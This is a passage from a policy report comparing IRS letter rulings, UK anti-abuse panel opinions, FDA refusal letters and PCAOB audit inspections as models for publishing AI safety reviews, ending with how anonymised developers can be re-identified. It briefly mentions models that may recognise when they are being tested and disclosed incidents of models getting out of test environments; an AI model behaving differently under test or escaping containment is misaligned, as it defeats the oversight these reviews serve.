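This saves effort on models that add no risk, but a mistake about Alder can carry over to its successors. The exception depends on the developer's judgement that Alder's risks were acceptable, which it may have reached despite its reviewer's objection. The objection does not carry over in the same way. Birch's developer could repeat the trial that Alder's reviewer rejected, and Birch's reviewer would not have to explain why the trial was now good enough.

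## Anonymised tax rulings that set no precedent

Since 1976, American law has required the tax authority to publish its rulings without identifying the taxpayer, but nobody may cite them as precedent. In Britain, the tax authority publishes anonymised opinions from outside experts on cases of suspected tax avoidance. Courts must consider an opinion on the case before them but need not follow it.

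### The end of secret rulings

A private letter ruling is a written answer from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to a taxpayer who asks how the law applies to a particular transaction, usually before carrying it out. Until the 1970s, the IRS normally sent each ruling only to the person who had asked for it. Law firms with many clients could build private collections of rulings, and critics complained of "secret law".

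In February 1972 the nonprofit Tax Analysts and Advocates asked the IRS for its rulings on a tax deduction for mining companies. According to Tax Notes (2000), it also asked for the related correspondence and technical advice memoranda, in which the IRS's national office tells a local office how to treat a named taxpayer. The IRS refused. It argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to private rulings and that, if it did, its exemptions protected them, according to *Recent Developments* (1973), a law review survey.

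A federal court ordered the IRS to release the letter rulings in 1973, and the D.C. Circuit agreed on 12 September 1974 in *Tax Analysts and Advocates v. I.R.S* (1974). The case concerned only the mining rulings, but in *Tax Analysts & Advocates v. IRS* (1975) a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the decision as covering unpublished letter rulings in general. The judge then paused any plan for opening the files until the Supreme Court decided whether to hear a related case.

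Congress acted first, adding section 6110 to the Internal Revenue Code in October 1976. A Senate subcommittee had already held the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975). The section opened letter rulings and technical advice memoranda to the public, but required the IRS to anonymise them first. Disputes about its reach continued for decades. Congress extended the section to advice from the IRS's chief counsel in 1998, and Tax Notes' *IRS Must Disclose Determinations Revoking or Denying Tax Exemptions* reports a later appeal court decision requiring the IRS to disclose letters that refuse or withdraw an organisation's tax exemption.

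### From request to publication

Suppose an invented family company, Harrow Tools of Ohio, wants to know whether it can split in two without its shareholders owing tax. The process has five steps:

1. Harrow sends the IRS its request, with a list of the details it wants removed before publication.
2. The IRS rules and mails Harrow a notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR 301.6110-5*, the notice includes a copy of the text marked with the proposed deletions and any substitutes, such as "Parent" for Harrow and "State A" for Ohio.
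3. If Harrow thinks the IRS has left in too much, it first asks the IRS to reconsider. If that fails, it can petition the Tax Court, anonymously if appropriate, within 60 days of the mailing.
4. The IRS opens the edited text to the public 75 to 90 days after the mailing, or within 30 days of a final court decision if that is later.
5. Readers can request the background file, which includes Harrow's request and supporting documents, with the same kinds of deletion. They can also sue for more of the text, and whoever opposes disclosure then has the burden of proof.

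The U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 6110* lists seven kinds of information that the IRS must delete, including names and other identifying details, trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information. Harrow can also ask for a delay of up to 90 days if it has not completed the split, and up to 180 more for good cause. These delays could keep the ruling out of public view for about a year after the notice.

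If an outsider, such as a politician, contacts the IRS about Harrow's ruling, the published version must give the date of the contact and the category of person who made it. For three years after publication, anyone can ask a court to reveal Harrow's name, and the court must do so if the evidence could reasonably support a finding of impropriety or undue influence.

A reader must also be able to find a relevant ruling among thousands. A regulation reproduced by Tax Notes requires a public index arranged by section of the Code and by subject.

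In 1999 Congress excluded advance pricing agreements, and the files behind them, from section 6110, so the IRS does not publish them even in anonymised form. Multinational companies use these agreements to settle with the IRS how their subsidiaries will price the goods and services they sell each other. The agreements consist largely of pricing methods and business data that a competitor would like to see, so removing the confidential parts might leave little worth reading. The IRS publishes an annual report with aggregate information about the agreements.

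### What others can do with Harrow's ruling

Under section 6110, a written determination "may not be used or cited as precedent" unless regulations allow it. The IRS will generally honour the ruling for Harrow if Harrow described the facts accurately and did what it said it would. But if a competitor copies the transaction, the IRS can tax the competitor differently.

The main argument for this rule is speed. IRS staff write each ruling for one taxpayer, using facts that the taxpayer supplied. If every ruling bound the IRS in later cases, senior officials would have to check each one much more carefully, and applicants would wait longer. When a question keeps coming up, the IRS can publish a revenue ruling, which is more thoroughly reviewed and which taxpayers in general can rely on.

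Courts still use private rulings as evidence of how the IRS reads the law. In Hanover Bank v. Commissioner (1962), taxpayers who wanted to deduct part of the price they had paid for bonds pointed to private rulings that had allowed other people similar deductions. The Supreme Court decided in the taxpayers' favour. It held that they could not rely on rulings issued to others, but that these rulings did reveal how the IRS had interpreted the statute. Courts have continued to cite this passage since section 6110 came into force.

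In 1955 the IRS told Remington Rand that its computers were exempt from an excise tax. IBM, which made similar machines, asked for the same treatment, and the IRS took more than two years to refuse. In IBM v. United States (1965), the Court of Claims ordered a refund of tax that IBM had paid while its competitor was exempt. Later courts have read the decision narrowly, mainly as protecting taxpayers that asked for their own ruling, so a company that only reads about a competitor's better treatment usually has no claim.

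Advisers also use the rulings to protect clients from a penalty. A taxpayer who underpays can avoid one of the penalties by showing "substantial authority" for the position taken, and Treasury regulations count private letter rulings issued since section 6110 took effect as authority. Harrow's ruling could therefore help a competitor avoid that penalty, even though the competitor can't use it as precedent. A ruling more than ten years old generally gets very little weight.

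### Has publication made the IRS more consistent?

Publication lets readers spot inconsistent rulings, but the published rulings are a skewed sample. If the IRS is inclined to rule against Harrow, it normally says so in advance, and Harrow can withdraw its request before there is a ruling to publish. A reader might therefore find ten approvals of similar splits and never learn that the IRS was inclined to reject an eleventh.

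The deletions can also make two rulings look contradictory when the outcomes differ because of a fact that the IRS removed from one of them. The background file might help, but it has gaps too.

The older rulings would allow a fairly direct test. Section 6110 also ordered the IRS to release rulings requested before November 1976, starting with the most recent, once it had the money. Researchers could take a recurring question, such as company splits, and compare how often the IRS treated similar facts differently before and after it expected outsiders to read its rulings. They would have to allow for changes in the law and for rulings that the IRS has since destroyed, which the section permits if they lack significant reference value.

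The British opinions provide more direct evidence, because later panels explain how they used earlier ones.

### Three experts and a test of reasonableness

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, can use the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) to cancel tax advantages from abusive arrangements. The *Finance Act 2013* defines an arrangement as abusive if nobody could reasonably think it a reasonable thing to do, given the tax law involved. Before using the rule, HMRC must generally get an opinion from the GAAR Advisory Panel on the arrangements or on equivalent ones.

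HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* (2018) describes a panel whose chair picks three members for each case, taking account of their expertise and any conflicts of interest. The three normally aim to finish within 60 days of receiving all the material. Members are unpaid and are not HMRC staff, but HMRC appoints them and provides their secretariat. They can conclude that the arrangements were reasonable, that they were not, or that there is not enough information to decide.

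A court or tribunal must take into account the panel's opinion on the arrangements before it. The same duty applies if HMRC has formally linked the taxpayer's case to one on which the panel has already given an opinion. The court may consider an opinion about somebody else's unlinked case, apparently under a statutory provision covering material that was public when the taxpayer entered into the arrangements. This gives opinions on unlinked cases a status close to that of persuasive precedent.

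In practice the opinions have more force than this suggests. If HMRC cancels a taxpayer's advantage under the rule, the taxpayer faces a penalty of 60% of its value, and Tax Journal suggests that the penalty has discouraged appeals. One opinion can also affect many people. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, and HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to taxpayers.

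### The gold bullion opinion

The GAAR Advisory Panel's first opinion, in its *Opinion Notice* (2017) of 18 July, concerned "the Company" and its two directors. Mr X indirectly owned 51% of the company and Mrs Y owned 49%. The panel rounded each director's reward to "about £150,000" because the precise figures did not matter.

The scheme had four steps:

1. The company arranged to buy gold for the directors from a dealer.
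2. The directors sold the gold immediately.
3. They paid the company's bill to the dealer, and the company recorded that it owed them the same amount.
4. In return for the gold, they promised to pay its price, adjusted for inflation, at a later date into a trust that the company had set up for its employees. They were potential beneficiaries of the trust.

If the trust had lent the directors £300,000, they would have owed income tax under rules introduced in 2011 to stop companies disguising pay. But those rules reduced the charge when an employee paid for an asset. The directors argued that their promise to the trust counted as payment for the gold and so cut the taxable amount to zero. The company also claimed an immediate deduction for the cost.

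HMRC and the taxpayers disagreed about whether the promise was on commercial terms and whether the directors would ever keep it. The panel reached its conclusion without deciding either point. This makes the opinion easier to reuse, because a later reader does not need to know who was right.

The panel's main reasons follow three questions in the Act:

- **Were any steps contrived or abnormal?** Yes. Using cash would have left everyone in much the same position and saved the fees for buying and selling gold. It was also abnormal for employees to take over the company's obligation to fund the trust.
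- **Was the result consistent with the policy behind the law?** No. The panel compared the scheme with the most likely ordinary transaction, in which the company would put money into the trust and the trust would lend it to the directors. The directors would have paid tax on that loan.
- **Did the scheme exploit a shortcoming in the law?** Yes. One relief for transactions involving assets excluded tax avoidance, but the neighbouring relief that the directors used did not. The panel thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had expected the relief to remove their tax bill.

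It concluded that neither entering into the scheme nor carrying it out was reasonable. An adviser could apply this reasoning to a scheme that used platinum, or to a company ten times the size, without knowing what business the first company was in.

### When the company appealed

The taxpayers in the panel's published, anonymised opinion were an orthodontics company and its two directors. They appealed against HMRC's tax assessments, and the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023) named all three and described the panel's opinion. They had stayed anonymous until they took the dispute to a public hearing.

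According to Tax Journal, this was the first case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal, and HMRC used the anti-abuse rule only as a fallback. The tribunal found that the gold was taxable pay under ordinary law, so it did not need to decide whether the scheme was abusive. Tax Journal's *Other cases that caught our eye* (2024) reports that the Upper Tribunal refused permission to appeal, which made the decision final.

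So this case doesn't show how much weight a court will give the panel, but it is an example of what a full hearing can add. The panel had left open whether the money the directors had promised to the trust would come back to them. After hearing from the directors, the tribunal found that it would.

### How later panels used the opinion

Four months after the first opinion, three panel members considered a similar gold scheme at a different company, where one director had received about £5 million. In the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice* (2017) of 9 November, they called the arrangements substantially similar to those in the "Earlier Similar Case" and reached the same conclusion "for similar reasons". They still worked through every statutory question and noted that a newer version of HMRC's guidance applied. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR Panel opinion of 25 June 2018* (2018) also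 cites two similar cases from earlier that year.

These panels treated earlier opinions as persuasive precedent, and similar taxpayers got similar results. But the second panel had read the first panel's opinion, so their agreement does not show that two panels working independently would agree.

In April 2019 a minister told Parliament that every case so far had gone in HMRC's favour, and Tax Adviser found that at least 80% of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. Panels can easily agree when cases are this similar. HMRC chooses which cases to refer, and *GAAR panel's first ruling* (Tax Journal, 2017) predicted that HMRC would refer mass-marketed schemes rather than risk losing over large corporate transactions.

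Two cases about company loans are more informative because the results differed. British law taxes certain companies on loans to their shareholders that are still unpaid more than nine months after the company's financial year ends. In December 2020 the panel decided that an "artificial repayment" (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2021) of such a loan was not reasonable. In April 2022 it reached the opposite conclusion about a shareholder who had borrowed £10.8 million from one company and repaid it with new loans from that company's subsidiary.

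According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2022), the panel in the second case thought the arrangements defeated the policy of the law and exploited a gap in it, but found no contrived steps. The subsidiary had charged a commercial rate of interest, and its loans could themselves lead to a tax charge. Above all, the panel thought the omission of loans between companies in a group was too "big and obvious" for the anti-abuse rule to repair.

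An adviser who saw only the two verdicts might think the panel had changed its mind. The panel's reasons point to differences that the Act makes relevant, such as whether the steps were contrived. The strongest argument for publishing reasons may be that they help readers tell an inconsistent decision from a justified distinction.

The published set may still leave out some of the most useful cases. HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017, last updated 2024) says that HMRC publishes only the opinions it can anonymise. Advisers can probably learn more from an unusual transaction than from another gold scheme, but the unusual transaction is harder to disguise.

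### What both systems rely on

| | American rulings | British panel opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | IRS staff | Three outside experts |
| Who starts the case | The taxpayer, usually before the transaction | HMRC, afterwards |
| Effect on other taxpayers | Not precedent, but evidence of the IRS's view | Courts may consider them; HMRC can formally apply them to equivalent schemes |
| Who can correct a mistake | The IRS and the courts | Tribunals and courts; Parliament can change the law |

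Both systems cover a large population of taxpayers. The IRS issues hundreds of letter rulings a year, so "Parent" in "State A" could be one of many companies. The British panel publishes few opinions, but promoters sell the same scheme to many clients.

The facts therefore recur. As recently as September 2026, Taxation's *Vol 198, Issue 5048* (2026) reported new panel opinions on disguised pay, this time for people employed through umbrella companies, which handle temporary workers' pay. Old opinions are useful because the facts recur, though Tax Adviser complained that taxpayers learn little from another opinion much like the last.

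The rules also stay in force long enough to apply to the next case. Both gold schemes fell under the 2011 rules on disguised pay, so the second group could use the first group's interpretation. An opinion on a relief that Parliament had since rewritten would have been much less useful.

The power to correct mistakes probably matters most. The IRS can revoke a bad ruling or publish a revenue ruling that replaces it, and a British taxpayer can ask a tribunal to reject the panel's view. Without such a power, a mistaken opinion could spread from case to case, and publication would make treatment more consistent only by repeating the mistake.

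AI safety review largely lacks three of these conditions, because a handful of developers produce the safety cases, companies rewrite their own rules within months, and no tribunal can overturn a reviewer's mistake. Some facts do recur, such as models that may recognise when someone is testing them and staff surveys that can't support the claims based on them. Anonymised determinations would probably work best on narrow questions like these, where the reasoning doesn't depend much on one company's rules or technology. A whole safety case is more like an advance pricing agreement, because so much of the argument depends on confidential methods. An AI review body that copied section 6110 might therefore have to publish findings on individual pieces of evidence and keep the full verdict confidential.

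## Published drug refusals and audit inspections in the United States

Two American regulators name the companies they judge, whereas the tax authority removes the taxpayer's name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has begun to publish its refusals, naming the company but blacking out trade secrets. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its reports name the audit firm but not the client whose accounts the firm checked.

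If AI reviewers copied the FDA, they would publish decisions about named developers. An AI body that copied the PCAOB would publish criticisms of a named reviewer, such as METR, without identifying the developer whose safety case the reviewer had judged.

### Why the FDA kept its refusals secret

When the FDA finishes reviewing an application and cannot approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies, which according to the FDA mostly concern safety, efficacy, manufacturing or bioequivalence (whether a copy of a drug acts in the body as the original does). It may also recommend ways to fix them, and the company can try again.

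If the FDA later approved the drug, the letter usually became public in the approval file. The FDA kept the other letters secret, partly because its regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential, and publishing a refusal would reveal that the company had applied. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, called the release of certain letters "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026).

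Staffing was also an obstacle to publication. In 2010 the FDA's transparency task force proposed releasing the letters, but industry objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. In a post quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he wrote that the obstacle was the staff needed to redact the letters, never industry's objections. Jungman and her colleagues considered letting companies check the redactions and appeal against them, but they lacked the people to run such a system. They also worried that an employee who accidentally disclosed confidential information might face criminal charges.

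### What companies told the public instead

When the letters were secret, the public mostly had to rely on the companies' press releases. In 2015 the BMJ published a study by Peter Lurie, an FDA associate commissioner, and colleagues, who could read both the letters and the press releases.

The study covered all 61 new drug applications that received their first complete response letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013, and counted only that first letter. To find the press releases, the researchers searched company websites, the wider internet and companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). They then split the letters and press releases into separate statements, sorted these into seven broad areas and 64 narrower ones, and looked for matches. A press release matched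 if it covered the same issue as the letter, even in less detail (Pink Sheet, 2015).

RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* gives the main results:

| Type of reason in the FDA's letters | Reasons given | Reasons companies disclosed | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 687 | 93 | 14% |
| Efficacy | 191 | 30 | 16% |
| Safety | 150 | 22 | 15% |

For 24 of the FDA's 61 refusal letters, no press release gave any of the agency's reasons, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). Companies issued no press release about 11 of these letters, and the press releases about the other 13 matched nothing in the letter. The agency asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and companies left this out about 40% of the time.

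The 14% figure gives every reason equal weight, so a company that announced one major problem and left out nine minor ones would count as disclosing only 10%. But companies disclosed safety and efficacy problems at nearly the same low rate as other reasons, so they were not just leaving out minor problems. The matching rule was also lenient, which would have raised the figures.

In 2025 the FDA cited the study when it said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for refusing drugs. Lurie had made the milder claim that companies' statements were typically accurate but left out most of the reasons. Readers may find omissions harder to deal with than false statements, because they could check every sentence of such a press release and find nothing wrong.

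FDA researchers later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency refuses to begin a full review because an application is inadequate. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) report that applicants disclosed 16 of 103 refusal letters and 35 (5%) of the 644 reasons in them.

These studies give reason not to rely on a developer's summary of an outside review. If a reviewer raised seven objections to the invented Alder safety case, the developer could truthfully announce that outside experts had examined its evidence and suggested more laboratory work. California's SB 53 would not clearly require it to say more.

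In its work with Anthropic, METR avoids the problem by publishing its own reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose having the auditor state that the company's summary is fair. That would help only if the auditor compared the summary with the full list of findings, because most of the drug companies' press releases would have passed a check for false sentences.

### What the FDA began publishing in 2025

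On 10 July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters about applications it had received between 2020 and 2024 and later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that most of the letters were already public in the approval files.

The FDA made the larger change on 4 September, when it posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but its policy was to leave company names in.

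By May 2026 the collection had grown to nearly 350 letters. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that more than half of the refusals in it involved manufacturing concerns, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. A company preparing an application could use this finding to see where others had failed. But the letters came in a zipped folder that readers had to sort through, often one file at a time, so finding a relevant precedent took much more work than in an indexed collection.

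Because the letters name the companies, readers can also compare them with what the companies said. After the FDA first refused Replimune's melanoma drug in July 2025, Replimune's chief executive said that the company and the agency had agreed on the design of the confirmatory study. In its second refusal, in April 2026, the FDA wrote that its advice had been consistent since March 2021. Investors would not have known about the dispute if the letter had been anonymised, although the letter doesn't prove that the agency was right.

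Publication has been intermittent since then. The FDA stopped posting new letters in April 2026, after a drug company petitioned against its methods. It confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more letters within days, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026) reports. It has also proposed a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and its former commissioner asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. On 2 October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the agency's commitment to explaining its decisions. Six weeks later, the agency appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

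### A roadmap for competitors

The most serious objection to the policy is that the published letters expose commercial information. The law firm Covington & Burling raised it in the April petition, which it filed for a drug company it did not name. According to the petition, the FDA left confidential details about clinical deficiencies unredacted in several letters, and its letter to Immedica Pharma "provided a roadmap to competitors on how to achieve FDA approval". Competitors may learn for free from a failed trial that another company paid for.

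Redaction mistakes are also hard to undo. Capricor Therapeutics complained that the FDA published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Such public criticism can lower a small company's value even if the company turns out to be right.

One reply is that the FDA could fix much of this without hiding names or ending publication. The petition asks it to warn the company before releasing a letter and allow ten days for a challenge. The IRS already lets taxpayers dispute its proposed deletions. Letters would appear somewhat later, and the FDA would need staff to handle the disputes, which is roughly the problem that stopped Gottlieb.

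Notice would not settle the whole disagreement, because the "roadmap" also makes a letter useful to anyone else. If the FDA removed every explanation of what evidence was missing, later applicants would learn only that an earlier application had failed. A reasonable compromise might be to publish what the agency expects of any applicant and redact details of the particular product. For example, the FDA would publish "The trial needed a comparison group" but redact the steps for making the drug.

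The same compromise could work for many AI reviews. A reviewer could publish its finding that Alder's developer needed to test volunteers in a laboratory, while redacting how Alder's filters recognise dangerous requests. Rivals who followed that advice would produce better safety cases, which would be a good outcome. The compromise is harder to apply when the reason for a conclusion is a trade secret, as with much of METR's evidence on the research speed-up inside Anthropic.

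There is some evidence that publication has changed what companies say. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, had the impression that companies were giving more detail about refusals, though Baral had not seen a formal measurement. One company, Disc Medicine, published its own letter alongside its announcement. Researchers could now repeat the 2015 comparison on refusals from before and after the change to see whether the 14% has risen.

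### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, much as AI evaluators depend on developers for access, so someone outside that relationship has to check their work. The board annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

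According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors pick some audits at random and others because the risk of error looks high. Within each audit, they concentrate on areas that are complex, where a mistake would matter most, or where auditors repeatedly fall short. The audit firm has no say in the selection, so it can't offer only its best work.

Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the audit. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they set it out on a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The board then decides whether the matter belongs in the report, which has four main parts:

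| Part of the report | What it covers | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | Yes, without the client's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control | Only if the firm does not fix them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months |

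In Part I.A, the board identifies each client by a letter and an industry, but omits the industry if it would give the client away. An invented entry might read: "Issuer A, a retailer. The firm relied on a list of stock from the client's computer system without testing whether the list was complete." Other auditors can learn from the entry without knowing which retailer it was.

Quality control means the firm's arrangements for doing good audits, such as how it trains and promotes partners, which clients it accepts and how it checks its staff's work. If inspectors found the same mistake about stock in five audits, they might trace it to poor training and criticise that training in Part II. The firm would then have a year to improve the training before the criticism became public.

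### Checking the work instead of the answer

The inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence under the board's standards, but they do not audit the retailer again. They often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client published. A deficiency in Part I.A therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors received false figures.

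Unlike an inspection, a duplicate review would test whether reviewers reach the same conclusion. Suppose two reviewers accept the Alder safety case, one after examining the volunteers' answers and the other after reading only the developer's summary. A duplicate review would show that they agreed, but an inspector would fault the second reviewer if the standard required reviewers to look at the data. The first reviewer might still have a clean inspection record even if Alder later turned out to be dangerous.

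Inspection can therefore reduce disagreement caused by carelessness or skipped steps, but two diligent reviewers could still disagree about whether 60 volunteers were enough. An inspector, like an official who holds every developer's file, could also compare METR's work on one company with Apollo's on another without revealing either company's secrets.

Such a scheme would need a written standard for sufficient evidence, which AI reviewers don't yet have. Inspectors would also need a right to see the reviewer's file. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic work on company hardware, so an inspector would probably need Anthropic's permission to read their notes unless the contract or a law gave the inspector access. Reviewers would have to keep better records than they might otherwise, because an inspector can't check a decision that a reviewer reached in conversation and never wrote down.

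### Have inspections made audits better?

The board's own figures suggest a large improvement. They cover the Big Four firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of listed American companies. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

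George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, doubts that audits improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have put the 2025 rate at 14% to 17%. With 64 audits examined at each firm, he estimates a probability of about one in 14,000 that luck explains the latest fall. When rates fell in 2024, the board issued a press release and a staff study of the improvement, but has published no similar explanation for the bigger fall in 2025.

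That calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or inspectors changed how they chose files. Because inspectors choose some audits for their risk, the figures don't measure how common deficiencies are among all audits.

Kramer thinks that pressure from inspections has substantially improved audits in the decades since 2002. Better evidence would be a measure inspectors don't control, such as how often companies have to correct their published accounts. Inspected audits would still need to be compared with uninspected ones on that measure, because accounting rules and the economy also change. An AI inspection body would face the same difficulty. If it reported fewer faults each year, outsiders would want some sign that it was still looking as hard, such as its results on practice cases with planted flaws.

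### Delay and selective secrecy

The case against the PCAOB's approach is that the public learns too little and learns it too late, and that firms can influence the findings in private. Reports on the 2024 inspections of the Big Four came out in March 2025, but reports on the 2025 inspections did not come out until August 2026. The PCAOB does not tell shareholders of "Issuer A" that their company's audit was deficient, although they have the strongest interest in knowing.

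A firm can also challenge a draft report before publication. It has 30 days to send the board its objections and, once the board has approved the final report, another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. Both steps are confidential. The board's four latest Big Four reports carry dates ranging from 21 May to 22 July, and Kramer suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. Readers of the final reports can't tell whether a firm did better audits or argued more successfully.

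Defenders of the secrecy can reply that a private criticism with a deadline gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem. If the criticism became public at once, the firm would have less to gain from fixing it quickly and more reason to fight it. A listed company's audit committee, the directors who hire and oversee its auditor, can also ask the firm about findings the board has not published. In 2025 the board interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs. Some said inspection reports helped them compare firms, and that they valued open discussion of quality control findings, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

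This is a fairly good answer on quality control, but it does not cover findings that are removed from a draft. An AI inspection body could keep the 12-month rule and still publish how many findings it removed after a reviewer objected, with a general reason for each. METR already allows a similar check by publishing both versions of some of its reviews.

### The board in December 2026

The PCAOB still exists, but it came close to being eliminated or losing its independence from the SEC. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of its members and approved a 2026 budget for the board of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (SEC, 2026). The board continues to inspect firms, and on 10 November it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialist units, according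 to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

The PCAOB's new chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality control. The SEC approved changes to the rule behind this plan on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). In June the board had also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

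A sensible argument for the new emphasis is that one fix to a firm's training could improve hundreds of audits. But the law makes findings about individual audits public and lets firms keep criticisms of their quality control private if they correct the problems in time. Unless the board changes what it reports, inspectors could learn more about the firms while the public learns less. The board seems aware of this. In the spring it asked what information readers would find most useful if inspections focused on quality control, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

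## Whether a decision can be anonymous when few companies are reviewed

The PCAOB can call an audit client "Issuer A, a retailer" without revealing which company it is, because the United States has many listed retailers. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a few ordinary details will often identify one. Another reviewer may need some of those details to apply the decision.

### How readers identify an unnamed company

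Re-identification means working out who an anonymised text describes by matching its details with other information. The difficulty depends largely on the anonymity set, the group of companies the text could describe.

Companies can be easy to re-identify even in a large collection of decisions. Researchers at the University of Zurich gathered 122,218 decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court, added decisions from two other federal bodies, and used an algorithm and manual searches to look for connections. In less than an hour, they identified the drug companies and medicines in 84% of the anonymised judgments, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*.

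Individuals were harder to find. In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tried language models on 7,673 Swiss rulings, and the models identified one person. Newer AI agents can search the web and do much better. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and their agent identified 226 of them for $1 to $4 each. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

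A reader of an anonymised AI determination barely needs to search to identify the developer, because there are so few candidates. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Suppose a determination could be about any of the six and reveals two things about the developer.

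One is whether the developer has disclosed that a model got out of a test environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports such disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The other is whether the developer has signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, and the example assumes that NVIDIA has not.

| | Signed the whole Code | Did not sign the whole Code |
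|---|---|---|
| Disclosed an incident | Anthropic, OpenAI | Meta |
| Disclosed none | Google | SpaceXAI, NVIDIA |

If two independent facts each halve a group of six companies, 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5 candidates remain on average. The table has the same average, with six companies in four boxes. Meta and Google are each alone in a box, so the two facts identify them. Each of the other four shares a box with one other company, so an outsider has an even chance of guessing right.

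A rival can narrow the candidates further because it can rule itself out. It starts from five companies, and the average number that fit the text falls to 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25. If the text fits only Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI knows that it describes Anthropic.

Some of the six candidates are also likelier than others. All five of METR's published reviews of risk arguments discussed earlier concern Anthropic, so Anthropic would be a good first guess for an unnamed sixth. A report's date can make guessing easier. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two model evaluations for 2026, one of an OpenAI model dated 26 June and one of an Anthropic model dated 22 September, so anyone could match an anonymised evaluation report from that September to Anthropic. According to METR (2026), METR lets only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased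 model they are testing and when, and those researchers use codenames.

Quotations can also reveal which company was reviewed. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 which company's model had written various stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Without a list of candidates, it correctly identified the developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers' models. A log of an agent's commands may be harder to attribute than a story, but a reviewer who quotes a paragraph of a model's reasoning to explain a finding has probably revealed the developer.

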